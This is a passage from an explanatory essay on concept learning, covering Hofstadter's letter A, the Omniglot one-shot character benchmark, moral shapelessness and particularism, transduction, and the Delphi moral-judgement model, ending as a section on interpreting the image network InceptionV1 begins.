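Bloch-Mullins rejects the premise that each theory explains its own share of the evidence. She argues that similarity theories can't fully explain even their best cases, because selecting the relevant features requires causal knowledge. Causal theories also depend on similarity, since someone who knows that birds fly because they have wings must still judge whether the thing in front of her is enough like a wing. Bloch-Mullins therefore proposes a single model in which causal knowledge and similarity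 work together from the start. In the context model's terms, causal knowledge would help to set the dimensions and their weights. She uses the experiments to illustrate the problem, not to prove her solution. Her model is still a sketch, so nobody can yet compare its predictions with those of Nosofsky's formula.

Goldstone and colleagues admit that assuming all concepts follow the same principles is controversial, and that there is no reason to assume this in advance. They think the assumption may be worth making because discovering such principles would be so valuable. That value is a good reason to look for a general theory, but it doesn't make finding one more likely.

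The search for a general theory has already had some success with prototypes and exemplars. The two rules use the same distance, the same exponential and the same final step, and differ only in whether a category is stored as one point or many. Other models store a few points for each category and so fill in a continuous range between the two. Machery's division between prototypes and exemplars therefore looks more like a difference in how much people average than a difference in kind. His case is stronger for theories, because storing more points wouldn't give someone an understanding of why a skunk's young are skunks.

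## The letter A and characters never seen before

Nosofsky's formula depends on a fixed list of dimensions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that no such list could cover even the letter A, and he made letters a central problem for artificial intelligence. In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) recall his argument that learning to recognise characters in all the ways people do involves most of the field's fundamental challenges.

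### Fifty-six capital As

*Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics* (Hofstadter, 1982) replies to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, whose program Metafont draws letters from adjustable settings, such as the width of a serif. Hofstadter calls these settings knobs. Knuth had printed Psalm 23 using 28 of them, changing each one slightly from character to character, so that the psalm begins in old-fashioned type and ends in modern type. Knuth also mentioned in passing a typeface a quarter of the way between Baskerville and Helvetica.

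Hofstadter thought this remark implied far more than Metafont could do. All the type in the psalm was a variation on one typeface, Monotype Modern. To blend two unrelated typefaces, a programmer would need one set of knobs that fits the As in both, and every setting in between would also have to produce an A. If any two typefaces could be blended like this, all typefaces would have to share the same knobs, and a machine with those knobs could produce every possible A and nothing else.

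Hofstadter countered this by printing 56 capital As from a catalogue of lettering. Some have no crossbar, and others have two or three. The A in a typeface called Stop seems to be neither closed at the top nor open at the bottom, though people often suggest that every A is both. Another typeface, Shatter, looks like broken Helvetica. Anyone who has seen Shatter can add a knob for it, but nobody would have thought of that knob while measuring Helvetica. Designers will keep inventing variations that nobody has anticipated.

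Type designers have looked for something simpler that different As have in common. *Why Meta-Font Struck a Nerve* (Zender, 2026) describes how Adrian Frutiger laid the most widely used typefaces on top of one another in 1979 and called their area of overlap a basic skeleton. This may work for ordinary print, but it leaves out the unusual typefaces that Hofstadter's argument depends on. Zender remarks that many people would say we still don't know exactly what defines an A.

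Hofstadter went further and claimed that no recipe for all As exists. He compared them to the truths of arithmetic, which no consistent set of formal rules can capture completely, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931. He admitted that this was a metaphor, not a proof. Taken literally, the comparison fails for pictures of a fixed size. A square of 64 by 64 dots, each black or white, allows 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ patterns. That number is finite, so if there is a fact about which patterns are As, a complete list of them is possible in principle. His examples do support the weaker claim that nobody could write a short list of strokes or shapes that covers all As and nothing else.

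Hofstadter thought letters could still be studied scientifically. He proposed that people recognise them by roles, such as "crossbar", rather than by fixed shapes. A part of a letter fills a role if it scores high enough on that role's tests, even if it fails some. This resembles Wittgenstein's family resemblance, but the same role can also occur in many letters, and people read a shape as the letter it fits best. An h can look very odd as long as it doesn't look more like a k. On this view, a person can't know what an A is without knowing about other letters too.

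Hofstadter's concepts are fluid, meaning that no fixed set of questions applies to every instance. For example, asking how wide an A's crossbar is makes no sense if two separate parts share the crossbar's role, or if nothing fills it. However, he didn't spell out the tests for being a crossbar, so his proposal left much of recognition unexplained.

*Letter Spirit* (Hofstadter and McGraw, 1993) described a project to turn these ideas into a program that would design all 26 lowercase letters in a consistent style. The letters were made of straight segments on a small grid, with no curves, serifs or changes in thickness. Indiana University, where Hofstadter and McGraw worked, called this a "gigantic simplification" of real typefaces.

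### A character as a program

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, took the opposite approach. They wrote down a theory of how people draw characters and used it to recognise characters that the computer had never met. In their model, each character is a short program for moving a pen. To invent one, the computer:

1. chooses how many strokes it will have, where a stroke lasts from when the pen touches the page until it lifts;
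2. builds each stroke from a library of smaller movements, with each choice depending on the movement before it;
3. sets the size and exact curve of each movement;
4. chooses where each stroke starts, which can be at the beginning or end of an earlier stroke, somewhere along it, or independent of it.

The program for a capital T might be a horizontal stroke followed by a vertical one that starts halfway along it. To draw a T, the computer runs this program with some random variation. It makes the movements slightly unsteady, shifts the starting points, stretches or tilts the whole character, and turns the pen's path into dots of ink. The probability of a particular result is

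*P*(character, drawing, image) = *P*(character) × *P*(drawing | character) × *P*(image | drawing)

where the vertical bar means "given". *P*(character) is high for characters made of common movements in common arrangements. *P*(drawing | character) falls as the pen's path strays from the program, and *P*(image | drawing) depends on how well the inked dots follow that path. The computer estimates what is common, and how much drawings of one character vary, from recordings of people drawing characters from other alphabets.

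To recognise a character, the computer works backwards. (An earlier paper by the same researchers has the title *One-shot learning by inverting a compositional causal process*.) It starts with a single image and no record of how anyone drew it. It searches for programs that could have produced the image, keeps the most probable ones, and adjusts each to fit a second image as well as possible. The second image's score is then roughly

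*P*(new image | example) ≈ *w*₁*P*(new image | program 1) + *w*₂*P*(new image | program 2) + …

where *w*₁ is the probability of program 1 given the example, and so on.

Suppose the example looks like an X. Program 1 draws two straight lines that cross, and has a probability of 0.9. Program 2 draws a ">" and a "<" whose points touch, and has a probability of 0.1. The computer compares two new images:

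| New image | Probability from program 1 | Probability from program 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An X with one long arm | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.0181 |
| Two curves back to back, like ")(" | 0.00001 | 0.003 | 0.000309 |

The lopsided X scores almost 60 times higher, so the computer chooses it. (Real scores are far smaller, because an image contains thousands of dots.)

Unlike an embedding, these programs are readable. Anyone can check whether the computer treated the X as two crossing lines or two touching corners, which shows why it chose one image over the other. The general plan is short enough to be surveyable, but the complete model is not, because it also includes the library of movements, the estimated probabilities and a search that nobody could carry out by hand.

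### The Omniglot test

To test the model, Lake and colleagues collected Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. *Measuring the Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Methods* (2019) explains that 20 people drew each character and the alphabets range from Greek to Alienese, an invented script from the television series *Futurama*.

The model learned about drawing in general from 30 of the alphabets, and the test used characters from the others. In each trial, a person or program saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 from its alphabet, all in someone else's handwriting. This is called a 20-way one-shot task, because there are 20 choices and one example. Guessing would be wrong 95 per cent of the time. Lake and colleagues also retrained some of the programs on only five alphabets, since few people know 30.

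| Who or what chose | Errors after 30 alphabets | Errors after 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | – |
| Program-learning model | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| The same model, limited to one stroke per character | 14.0% | – |
| Network designed for comparing pairs of images | 8.0% | – |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Network that can also generate images | 34.8% | – |
| Simple measure of the distance between inked dots | 38.8% | – |

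The 40 people worked quickly and had no reward for accuracy, so they could probably have done better than 4.5 per cent. The model also learned from recordings of pen movements, while the networks learned only from finished images, so comparing them doesn't separate the value of the theory from the value of the extra data. The one-stroke version is a better test of the theory, and its errors suggest that building characters from several parts matters a great deal.

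The same programs can produce new drawings, so Lake and colleagues tested whether judges could tell these from drawings by people. Nine people each saw one example of a character and drew a new one, and the model made nine drawings from the same example. Judges who saw the two sets side by side identified the machine's set 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. When the machine's drawings came from the one-stroke version of the model, judges were right 65 per cent of the time. When judges instead watched films of the drawings being made by people and by the full model, they were right 59 per cent of the time, so the model reproduced the shapes better than the movements.

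In another test, people and the model saw a few letters of an unfamiliar alphabet and invented more to match. Judges identified the source of the new letters correctly 49 per cent of the time on average, but this is misleading because eight of the 35 judges did reliably better than chance and ten did reliably worse. A judge who is consistently wrong must be noticing some difference, so about half the judges could apparently tell the two sources apart, though many of them mistook one for the other.

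### Networks that know nothing about strokes

Over the next few years, many researchers made the task easier, and networks seemed to catch up. The researchers took the candidate characters from different alphabets, which made them easier to tell apart, and enlarged the training set by counting rotated characters as new ones. Under these conditions, one network, which compares embeddings, had an error rate of only 4.0 per cent. When Lake and colleagues retrained it and gave it the original test in 2019, its error rate was 13.7 per cent, rising to 30.1 per cent when it was trained on five alphabets.

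Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, did better on the original test. Their network relates patches within each image, then compares the patches of one image with those of the other. Trained on 30 alphabets without rotated characters, it had an error rate of 2.5 per cent, lower than that of the people or the program-learning model. It made no errors when a further step matched all 20 drawings to the 20 characters at once, but that step requires knowing that no two drawings show the same character. With five alphabets, its error rate rose to 21 per cent. Adding rotated characters reduced this to 4.9 per cent, close to the program-learning model's 4.2.

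So a recogniser doesn't need a theory of drawing to do well on this task, though with one it can learn from far fewer characters. The network may also have learned something like strokes on its own, since Polis and Ilin found that the patches it matched tended to belong to the same stroke in both drawings. Yet when they gave it the pen's positions instead of images, its error rate rose to 14.5 per cent. They suspect that this version was worse at handling small shifts in a character's position.

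Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022), in *OmniPrint*, described recent results on Omniglot as almost perfect and offered a generator of printed characters as a harder replacement. They also complained that Omniglot's characters look unnatural because people drew them online. Success on Omniglot doesn't mean that machines can read most scripts. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) reports that text-reading models still struggle beyond a handful of scripts. Reading differs from the Omniglot task because nobody gives the model an example of each character to compare with the page.

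A network trained only to match characters also can't draw one or split it into strokes, whereas the program-learning model does all three with the same programs. Lake and colleagues reported in 2019 that no new system had attempted all of their tasks together. They regard this range of abilities as part of having a concept. That is a reason to prefer their model as a theory of what people know about characters, but it isn't evidence about how people recognise them. Similar error rates don't show that either, as with the retinas. However, Lake and colleagues cite earlier experiments which suggest that people work out pen movements when they look at unfamiliar characters.

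### What else has a known way of being made?

The model succeeds because people draw all these characters in much the same way, using a limited set of movements that leave visible traces. Speakers similarly combine a few dozen sounds into syllables and syllables into words, and Lake and colleagues report that an early model of this kind captured some of how English speakers learn Japanese words. They suggest the approach might also work for gestures and dance moves, for trees, which grow by repeating simple steps, and for tools, which have parts with functions. For most of these, they were proposing research rather than reporting results.

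Knowing the process that produced something isn't always enough to recognise it. A beginner who knows that igneous rocks all cooled from molten rock still can't tell by looking that obsidian and granite belong together. She would also have to know that slow cooling produces large crystals and fast cooling can produce glass. For faces, the useful process is how a photograph is made, not how a face grows. A model of how heads turn and lights move could explain much of the difference between two pictures of Ruth, though someone would still have to learn what Ruth looks like. Games have no comparable process, because people can invent them however they like.

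Decorative typefaces don't fit the model as it stands. Omniglot's drawings of a character differ because 20 people copied the same design, whereas Hofstadter's As differ in the design itself. Ordinary unsteadiness of the hand wouldn't turn a Helvetica A into the A in Stop. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't explicitly represent symmetry, parallel lines or optional parts, such as the bar some people put through a 7. They could add optional crossbars, and perhaps an instruction to break a letter into pieces, but these would be more knobs added after the fact.

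Designers make such letters by choosing a style and carrying it through the alphabet. The model does a little of this when it invents letters by reusing strokes from the examples. But a theory can describe the movements of handwriting without mentioning whether anyone recognises the result. The designer of Stop had to judge whether readers would still accept that shape as an A. A theory of how designers make letters would have to include that judgement, which is the ability it was supposed to explain.

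## Kind, cruel and wrong acts

Whether a shape still counts as an A depends partly on what readers will accept, and whether an act counts as cruel may depend on people in a similar way. In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell argued that someone who doesn't share a community's moral outlook might be unable to predict which new acts its members will call cruel, however carefully she has studied the acts they have already called cruel.

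People call an act cruel because of what happened, such as who did what to whom and why. If two acts were alike in all these respects, one couldn't be cruel and the other not. Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. McDowell accepted it, but thought that if we described all the cruel acts we know of without using moral words, there might be nothing in the descriptions that groups just these acts together. A person may have to understand cruelty before they can see why the acts belong together.

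Simon Blackburn named this idea shapelessness. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes several philosophers' examples. Margaret Little points out that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, although the pain of a spinal tap isn't. In Simon Kirchin's example, refusing to share chocolate with a young child who badly wants it might be cruel, but it might be kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing might be kinder after all. Kirchin thinks such variations can go on indefinitely.

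According to Debbie Roberts, if cruel acts had a descriptive feature in common, an outsider could learn to use the word "cruel" as insiders do without sharing any of their concerns. She finds this implausible, and thinks shapelessness, the lack of any such common feature, readily explains why.

The claim could mean only that no description of cruel acts is part of the meaning of "cruel". Researchers might then still discover one, as chemists discovered what makes something gold. The stronger claim is that no such description exists, and only this would rule out a definition. McDowell said that there *may* be no way of grouping the acts, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument in the literature that there is none.

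### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, relies on holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against the act, in another. Atomists hold that a feature that is a reason in one case is a reason of the same kind in every case.

In *A Defense of a Particularist Research Program*, Leibowitz (2008) illustrates holism with job applicants. An applicant's strong desire for the job is a reason to hire her as a philosopher in a philosophy department, but a reason not to hire her as a guard at Abu Ghraib, the Iraqi prison where American soldiers abused detainees.

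Some atomists reply that only basic reasons have to stay the same. The fact that a statement is a lie may not count against it in a game that involves bluffing, but they say dishonesty always counts against a statement. This saves the principle, but "dishonest" is much closer to a moral word than "false" is. Someone has to judge that bluffing in a game isn't dishonest, and a defender of shapelessness will say that no description could replace that judgement.

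However, holism alone doesn't rule out a short rule. Let *k* be how keen an applicant is, and let *g* be 1 for the philosophy department and −1 for the prison. Suppose keenness changes the case for hiring by *k* × *g* points. Under this short rule, a keenness of 3 adds 3 points in the department and subtracts 3 at the prison. Particularists must also claim that the circumstances that can reverse a reason are too many or too varied to list.

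Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argued in 2006 that holists are committed to principles anyway. Whatever reverses a reason must itself be a feature of the situation. So someone who knows that a particular act was right, and can list the reasons that made it right, can construct a principle. The principle is that any act with the same reasons is right, provided that nothing in the situation stops them from being reasons and that no other moral reasons are present.

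Leibowitz doubts that this deserves to be called a principle, because it seems to add little to supervenience. It would also be a poor guide for an outsider. To apply it, she would have to tell whether anything in the situation stops a reason from counting, which particularists say she cannot do.

### The argument from learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They agree that moral verdicts can change repeatedly as we learn more facts. We learn that someone broke a promise and conclude that she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life and decide that she acted rightly. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first verdict. All the facts that changed our minds were descriptive, so something must connect the descriptions with the verdicts.

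Their main argument, as Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reports it, goes roughly like this:

1. People learn words such as "game" and "wrong" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply these words correctly to cases they have never met.
3. They can't have learned the new cases one by one, so they must have latched on to something that connects them with the old ones.
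4. If the instances had nothing in common that one could describe without the word, there would be nothing to latch on to.
5. So the instances do have something in common, though it may be enormously complex.

The instances of a concept may have a list of alternatives in common. If some games involve competition, others skill and the rest amusement, then all games share the property of involving competition, skill or amusement. Wittgenstein dismissed a suggestion of this kind as playing with words. But the list is informative, because some game could turn out to involve none of the three, whereas a list that simply names every game couldn't fail in this way.

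Dancy replied that people can learn a concept without recognising any feature that all its instances share. He appealed to Rosch's work on typicality, which suggests that people learn features that only the typical members of a category have. He also suggested that neural networks could show how someone might sort situations without using principles.

This reply works against the idea that everyone who recognises birds has learned a feature found in every bird. It works less well against step 5, because everything that a prototype rule classifies as a bird shares the property of being closer to the average bird than to the average of any other category. In *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson* (2009), the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni similarly note that a network whose weights no longer change defines a function from input features to categories,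 as does a model that gives each new item the label of the most similar known one. Either function counts as a pattern in the sense that Jackson, Pettit and Smith need, provided its inputs are descriptive.

Tsu defends shapelessness with several further replies. One comes from Jay Garfield, who argued that human minds are limited, so people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear. Nobody has produced such a pattern for games, let alone for wrong acts, which suggests that people learn these words in some other way.

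Garfield's premise looks doubtful now. A face network shows that a learner can apply a pattern to new cases without being able to state it, even if the pattern is long, though such a network isn't a human mind. Tsu allows that a pattern might be too complex to put into words, but says Jackson, Pettit and Smith would then need to explain how people grasp it. The way networks are trained provides at least the beginnings of an explanation.

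Another of Tsu's examples is jade. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people consistently call both jade, so consistent use of a word doesn't prove that the things it applies to have a common nature. Jade still isn't shapeless in the sense that matters for recognition, because a chemist who had no idea why anyone valued it could sort stones correctly using the three-word description "jadeite or nephrite".

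McDowell's own explanation of how people agree about new cases gives Tsu a better reply. McDowell thought that competent speakers apply a concept to new cases in the same way because they share a "form of life", which includes their sense of what is funny, what is outrageous and which things are similar. On this view, the way people respond to the instances may be what unites them. Tsu describes an elderly man who dances in colourful costumes in front of his aged parents. A Chinese observer would see filial piety, but a foreigner might watch several performances, notice what they have in common, and still not understand why anyone would call them pious.

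The foreigner certainly can't explain why the locals call some things pious, but after enough examples he might still predict what they will call pious next. McDowell's account explains how insiders learn the word, but it doesn't settle whether their shared responses follow a pattern an outsider could describe. Tsu claims only that the argument from learning fails to refute shapelessness, not that shapelessness has been proved.

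### How long a pattern may be

Both sides discuss whether there is a "pattern", but the word can mean very different things. Leibowitz shows how little it can mean by putting every possible right act into a group called Group-R. An act is then right if and only if it belongs to Group-R. Rightness supervenes on descriptive facts, so each act in the group has a full description that contains no moral words. The biconditional therefore connects descriptions with verdicts and has no exceptions, but it is useless because nobody could draw up the group without first judging every act.

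| What connects descriptions with verdicts | What supports its existence | Could it help with a new case? |
|---|---|---|
| An endless list of right acts, each described in full | Supervenience | No |
| A pattern too long to state, which learners pick up from examples | The argument from learning | Yes, but only for someone who has already learned it |
| A pattern short enough to state | Only an example of one that works | Yes, for anyone who can apply its terms |

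The argument from learning supports the existence of a learnable pattern, which may or may not be short. A particularist can accept this, because a pattern that nobody can state is hardly a principle. But a defender of shapelessness can't accept it if the pattern is purely descriptive. Väyrynen makes the same distinction when he says that shapelessness wouldn't follow if the only patterns were too complex to capture in language or thought.

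The centuries-long failure to write down the rules of morality is therefore evidence only against a short pattern. Evidence against a long one would have to come from a person or machine that had learned from a great many descriptions of acts and still couldn't predict how people would judge the next one.

### Is morality a special case?

Many philosophers have used shapelessness to draw conclusions about values in particular, for instance that goodness can't be a natural property like any other. Väyrynen argues that the examples don't support such conclusions, because words that have nothing to do with values are shapeless too.

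We probably can't say what all painful experiences have in common without using the word "painful" or relying on our understanding of it. The same may be true of biological terms for body parts. An organism can sometimes develop a structure normally even after a gene involved in its development stops working, so biologists may be unable to define the structure by its underlying genes and molecules. Even "horse" and "red" are notoriously hard to analyse. In each case, someone given some of the instances, described in other terms, may be unable to predict the rest. If "cruel" is like this too, the reason may be that few words have exact equivalents, and not that cruelty is a moral matter.

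McDowell could accept that shapelessness is everywhere, because he thought that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations that people acquire when they learn the rule. Väyrynen replies that the conclusions about values would then depend on a very general and controversial philosophy.

Some of the apparent disorder also comes from words whose standards change with the context. An old redwood is far older than an old bumblebee, so the things people call "old" have no age in common. Once we fix the context, the disorder disappears, because the old bumblebees are those above a certain age.

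Väyrynen thinks that whether someone is selfish may depend on a calculation that a person could grasp without having the idea of selfishness. Suppose that being selfish means putting one's own happiness ahead of a sufficiently greater gain for other people, and that in some context "sufficiently" means 10 units of happiness. Tom takes the last seat on a bus, which gives him 2 units but would have given 13 to a woman on crutches. The difference is 11, so Tom is selfish. In a context where the standard is 20, he isn't.

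This shows how a moral word could have a descriptive pattern within each context. But Väyrynen leaves open how a context sets the standard. If people set it by judging what would be selfish of Tom in the circumstances, the pattern depends on the judgement it was supposed to replace. Words such as "morally good" also raise the problem of how to weigh several qualities against each other. Väyrynen thinks that a context can fix the weights too, and points out that philosophy departments hire people even though originality, clarity and rigour all matter.

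### From known cases to a new one

Even if people's verdicts follow a pattern, the people themselves may not have it in mind, consciously or otherwise. In *Moral particularism and transduction*, Harman (2005) thought that someone can reasonably accept a moral judgement without first accepting a general principle, even tacitly. He drew on the work of Vladimir Vapnik, who helped to found the statistical theory of learning.

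We usually reason from examples by inferring a general rule from known cases and then applying it to a new case. Vapnik's alternative, transduction, goes straight from the known cases to the new ones. It also uses information about which new cases have come up, without being given their correct answers.

Suppose a new teacher wants to know which teasing her school regards as cruel. Colleagues have told her about one incident that upset a pupil for 2 minutes and wasn't cruel, and another that upset a pupil for 8 minutes and was. She has three more to judge, which upset pupils for 3, 4.5 and 6 minutes.

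She could start with a rule that anything longer than 5 minutes, the point halfway between the known cases, is cruel. Or she could order all five incidents by length, assume that those close together deserve the same verdict, and divide them at the widest gap. The gaps are 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 2 minutes, so the division comes between 6 and 8 minutes.

| Minutes upset | Rule fixed from the two known cases | Division at the widest gap |
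|---|---|---|
| 2 (known) | Not cruel | Not cruel |
| 3 | Not cruel | Not cruel |
| 4.5 | Not cruel | Not cruel |
| 6 | Cruel | Not cruel |
| 8 (known) | Cruel | Cruel |

The verdict on the 6-minute incident changes because of the other incidents still to be judged. The teacher also has no view about a 7-minute incident, and doesn't need one until it happens. Her method works only if cruel and harmless teasing tend to form separate clumps. When an assumption of this kind holds, the new cases contain useful information that the halfway rule ignores. Harman reports that transduction can be more effective than generalising first, so he concludes that it can be reasonable, in morality as elsewhere. He says that whether people actually reason this way is a difficult empirical question.

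Thagard (2009) points out in *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices* that inferring directly from case to case is an old idea. Bertrand Russell argued that if we know that certain men have died, we do better to infer directly that Socrates is mortal than to go through "all men are mortal", because the general claim is more likely to be wrong. Thagard also gives the exemplar models that psychologists use to predict how people sort things as an example of this kind of inference. But the teacher's verdict changed because her method took account of which new cases were waiting to be classified, and Thagard knew of no psychological theory of concept learning, and no experiment, in which people do this.

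Thagard also thinks that we want more from reasoning than reliability. Someone who remembers many drunks can recognise another by his stagger. If she also knows that alcohol impairs control of the muscles, she can explain why he staggers. Explanation matters at least as much for moral judgement, since a person who calls a colleague cruel can expect him to ask why.

*Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"* (Shafer, 2009) questions Vapnik's assumption that old and new cases come from the same probability distribution. In 1703 Leibniz raised a similar doubt about Jacob Bernoulli's plan to estimate people's chances of dying from past deaths, because new diseases might appear. The same doubt applies to cruel acts, because people find new ways to be cruel. Shafer adds that prediction can still succeed when the mix of cases changes, as long as the relation between the features and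 the right answers stays fairly stable. Holists expect that relation to be unstable for any single feature, so the method would need descriptions full enough to include whatever makes a reason count the opposite way.

Shafer's example of a juror is closer still to moral disputes. Opposing lawyers compare the case with different sets of earlier cases, and the juror has to choose between the comparisons. Shafer thinks machine learning cannot help her choose. People who disagree about abortion face a similar choice when some compare it with contraception and others with infanticide. Harman and Kulkarni reply that they never meant statistical learning theory to cover all reasoning, and that it works well enough if conditions change slowly.

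Transduction partly supports particularism. The teacher reached her verdicts without a principle about how many minutes of upset make teasing cruel. But "divide the line at the widest gap" is a short procedure, and a colleague who knew it could predict all her verdicts. So a person can judge cruelty without a principle about it, even if their judgements follow a pattern that someone else could write down.

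### Guarini's networks

Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor, examined Dancy's suggestion about neural networks by training simple recurrent networks to classify situations as permissible or impermissible. The networks process a description piece by piece, combining each new piece with their internal activity from the previous step. Guarini presents them in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) and in later work.

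In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) examined how training had changed the networks' internal units. He explains that a trained network arranges the cases in a space where similar ones lie close together, much as a face network does with photographs. He found that he could interpret this arrangement in terms of implicit reasons, even though the networks were given no list of principles and so might seem to fit particularism. A purely holistic reading of how the network worked ran into problems.

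Guarini described these reasons using what philosophers call contributory standards. Under such a standard, a feature counts for or against an act without settling the verdict. For example, "Killing someone counts against an act" remains true even if killing in self-defence is permissible. Guarini calls a standard surveyable if its length and complexity are limited. He takes surveyable contributory standards to be attempts to put into words the dimensions along which moral cases resemble or differ from each other.

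On this view, people could state many of the individual things that matter morally, even if nobody could state how they combine. That would explain why moral arguments contain many short general claims although no short theory predicts all our verdicts. The view also weakens Dancy's appeal to networks, since a network that nobody programmed with standards may still sort cases in a way that standards describe.

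This evidence is limited, however, because networks learn whatever regularities their training cases contain. If killing counts against an act throughout the training set, a network will treat it that way, so finding the standard inside the network is mainly evidence about the cases. A holist could ask Guarini to try again with cases in which features switch between counting for and against an act as often as she thinks they do in real life. Guarini also grants that his network can't represent reasons to itself or offer them to anyone else, so it models how people sort cases but not how they argue about them.

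### Delphi

A much larger network provides a rough test of whether an outsider could learn to predict moral verdicts. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, which takes a short description of a situation and outputs a verdict such as "it's rude". The project follows the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgements of many cases and look for patterns in them.

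The researchers began with a version of T5, a language model with 11 billion weights, that had extra training on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations. Most of the judgements came from educated white people in the United States who do small online tasks for pay. People made fewer than 1.7 million separate judgements, because the researchers produced many entries by rewording the originals, reversing them or combining them with details of the situation.

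Other online workers then checked Delphi's answers to 1,000 situations that it hadn't trained on, with three people judging each answer. They judged 92.8 per cent of its answers right. GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent, or 82.8 per cent with some examples in its instructions, and GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent without examples. These general-purpose models are now several generations old. The test was fairly lenient, since the checkers only had to find an answer plausible, and someone who would have said "it's fine" may also accept "it's understandable". The new situations also came from the same collections as the training examples.

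Delphi reached 86.9 per cent accuracy with only 0.1 per cent of the training examples, but needed the full set to reach 93.2 per cent.

The results most relevant to holism concern small changes to a situation. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. To test such changes systematically, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with more or less context. When the added context made people's judgements more or less favourable, Delphi's outputs always shifted in the same direction, and the size of the shift also matched in 74.5 per cent of cases. So a trained network can learn, at least for ordinary examples, how one consideration alters the force of another.

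Delphi isn't the outsider in McDowell's argument, who starts from descriptions without moral content. It may resemble the outsider that Roberts thought implausible, since it has no pets, parents or feelings, but T5 had learned from huge amounts of text in which people praise, blame and excuse each other. Many of the situations also contain partly moral words, such as "cheated", "stereotypes" and "fake news", so describing an act as spreading fake news already involves most of the moral judgement.

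A fairer test would describe acts only by what people did, said and felt, and use a network that had never trained on moral talk. If the network could still predict which new acts people call cruel, that would be strong evidence against shapelessness. Delphi's success is weaker evidence because it shows only that a particular group's verdicts follow a pattern that a machine can learn from words, including some moral ones.

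### Where Delphi fails

Delphi repeats some of the mistakes of the people it learned from. It answers that eating with the left hand is normal in India, where many people find it offensive. To look for prejudice, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements overall and about 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" lowered the overall figure to 0.2 per cent. This suggests that Delphi sometimes took the original statements as claims about how the world is.

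Delphi also made mistakes that few people would make. The public could put questions to an early version online from October 2021, and Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* gives some of its answers. It rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay and spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi also had trouble with illegal acts. The researchers said that being in a hurry never excuses running a red light, but an emergency might.

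These failures fit the problem of the pupil who adds 2 correctly until he reaches 1000. Delphi's answers agreed with people's on the kinds of situation in the Norm Bank, but that agreement didn't settle how it would judge genocide that creates jobs. A particularist can say that moral life constantly produces cases unlike the earlier ones. But the failures are poor evidence for shapelessness, because people reject the genocide at once and can say why. A short principle gives the right answer where the learned pattern fails, which isn't true of most of the endless variations on the bear cases.

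### Adding ten principles

Jiang and colleagues tested whether stated principles could correct such mistakes. They built a hybrid system that combined Delphi with ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, including "do not kill" and "do not cause pain".

The hybrid first rewords a situation in several ways and breaks it into parts. For example, "shooting a bear to save your child" contains "shooting a bear" and "save your child". Delphi judges each version and each part, while another program applies the principles. The system then marks every pair of judgements that conflict and searches for the overall verdict that violates the fewest constraints. Delphi alone gave a neutral verdict on mass genocide for the greater good. But it judged "mass genocide" negatively, the rule against killing also yielded a negative judgement, and the hybrid's final verdict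 was negative.

On extreme questions that visitors to the website had used to trick Delphi, the hybrid was 3.7 per cent more accurate than Delphi. On the ordinary situations in the Norm Bank it was 2.0 per cent less accurate. So the principles helped where the case was unusual but the right answer obvious, and slightly reduced accuracy where many small considerations mattered. This is roughly what one would expect if moral judgement follows a long pattern that includes a few short principles, though differences this small are weak evidence for that.

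The experiment also doesn't cleanly compare principles with learned judgement, because the hybrid relies on learned judgement to recognise when any of its ten principles applies. "Do not kill", for example, applies only to acts that involve killing, and a description may not mention the killing. The hybrid therefore uses another trained network to infer what is likely to happen, what the person wanted and how others will see the act. Kant's point that rules need judgement to apply them holds for this machine too.

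## An image classifier taken apart

The Delphi paper measures what the model does but doesn't trace how its billions of weights do it. Other researchers have tried this kind of tracing with InceptionV1, a much smaller network that Google introduced in 2014. It has several million weights and sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of a standard collection called ImageNet.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed reading the network one unit at a time. It made three claims, which it called speculative: networks consist of features that people can understand, such as curves and wheels; the weights connect these features into circuits that people can also understand; and similar features and circuits form in different networks. If these claims are true, someone could in principle write a readable account of how InceptionV1 recognises a car, although nobody programmed it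 to do so.

### Ten units that respond to curves

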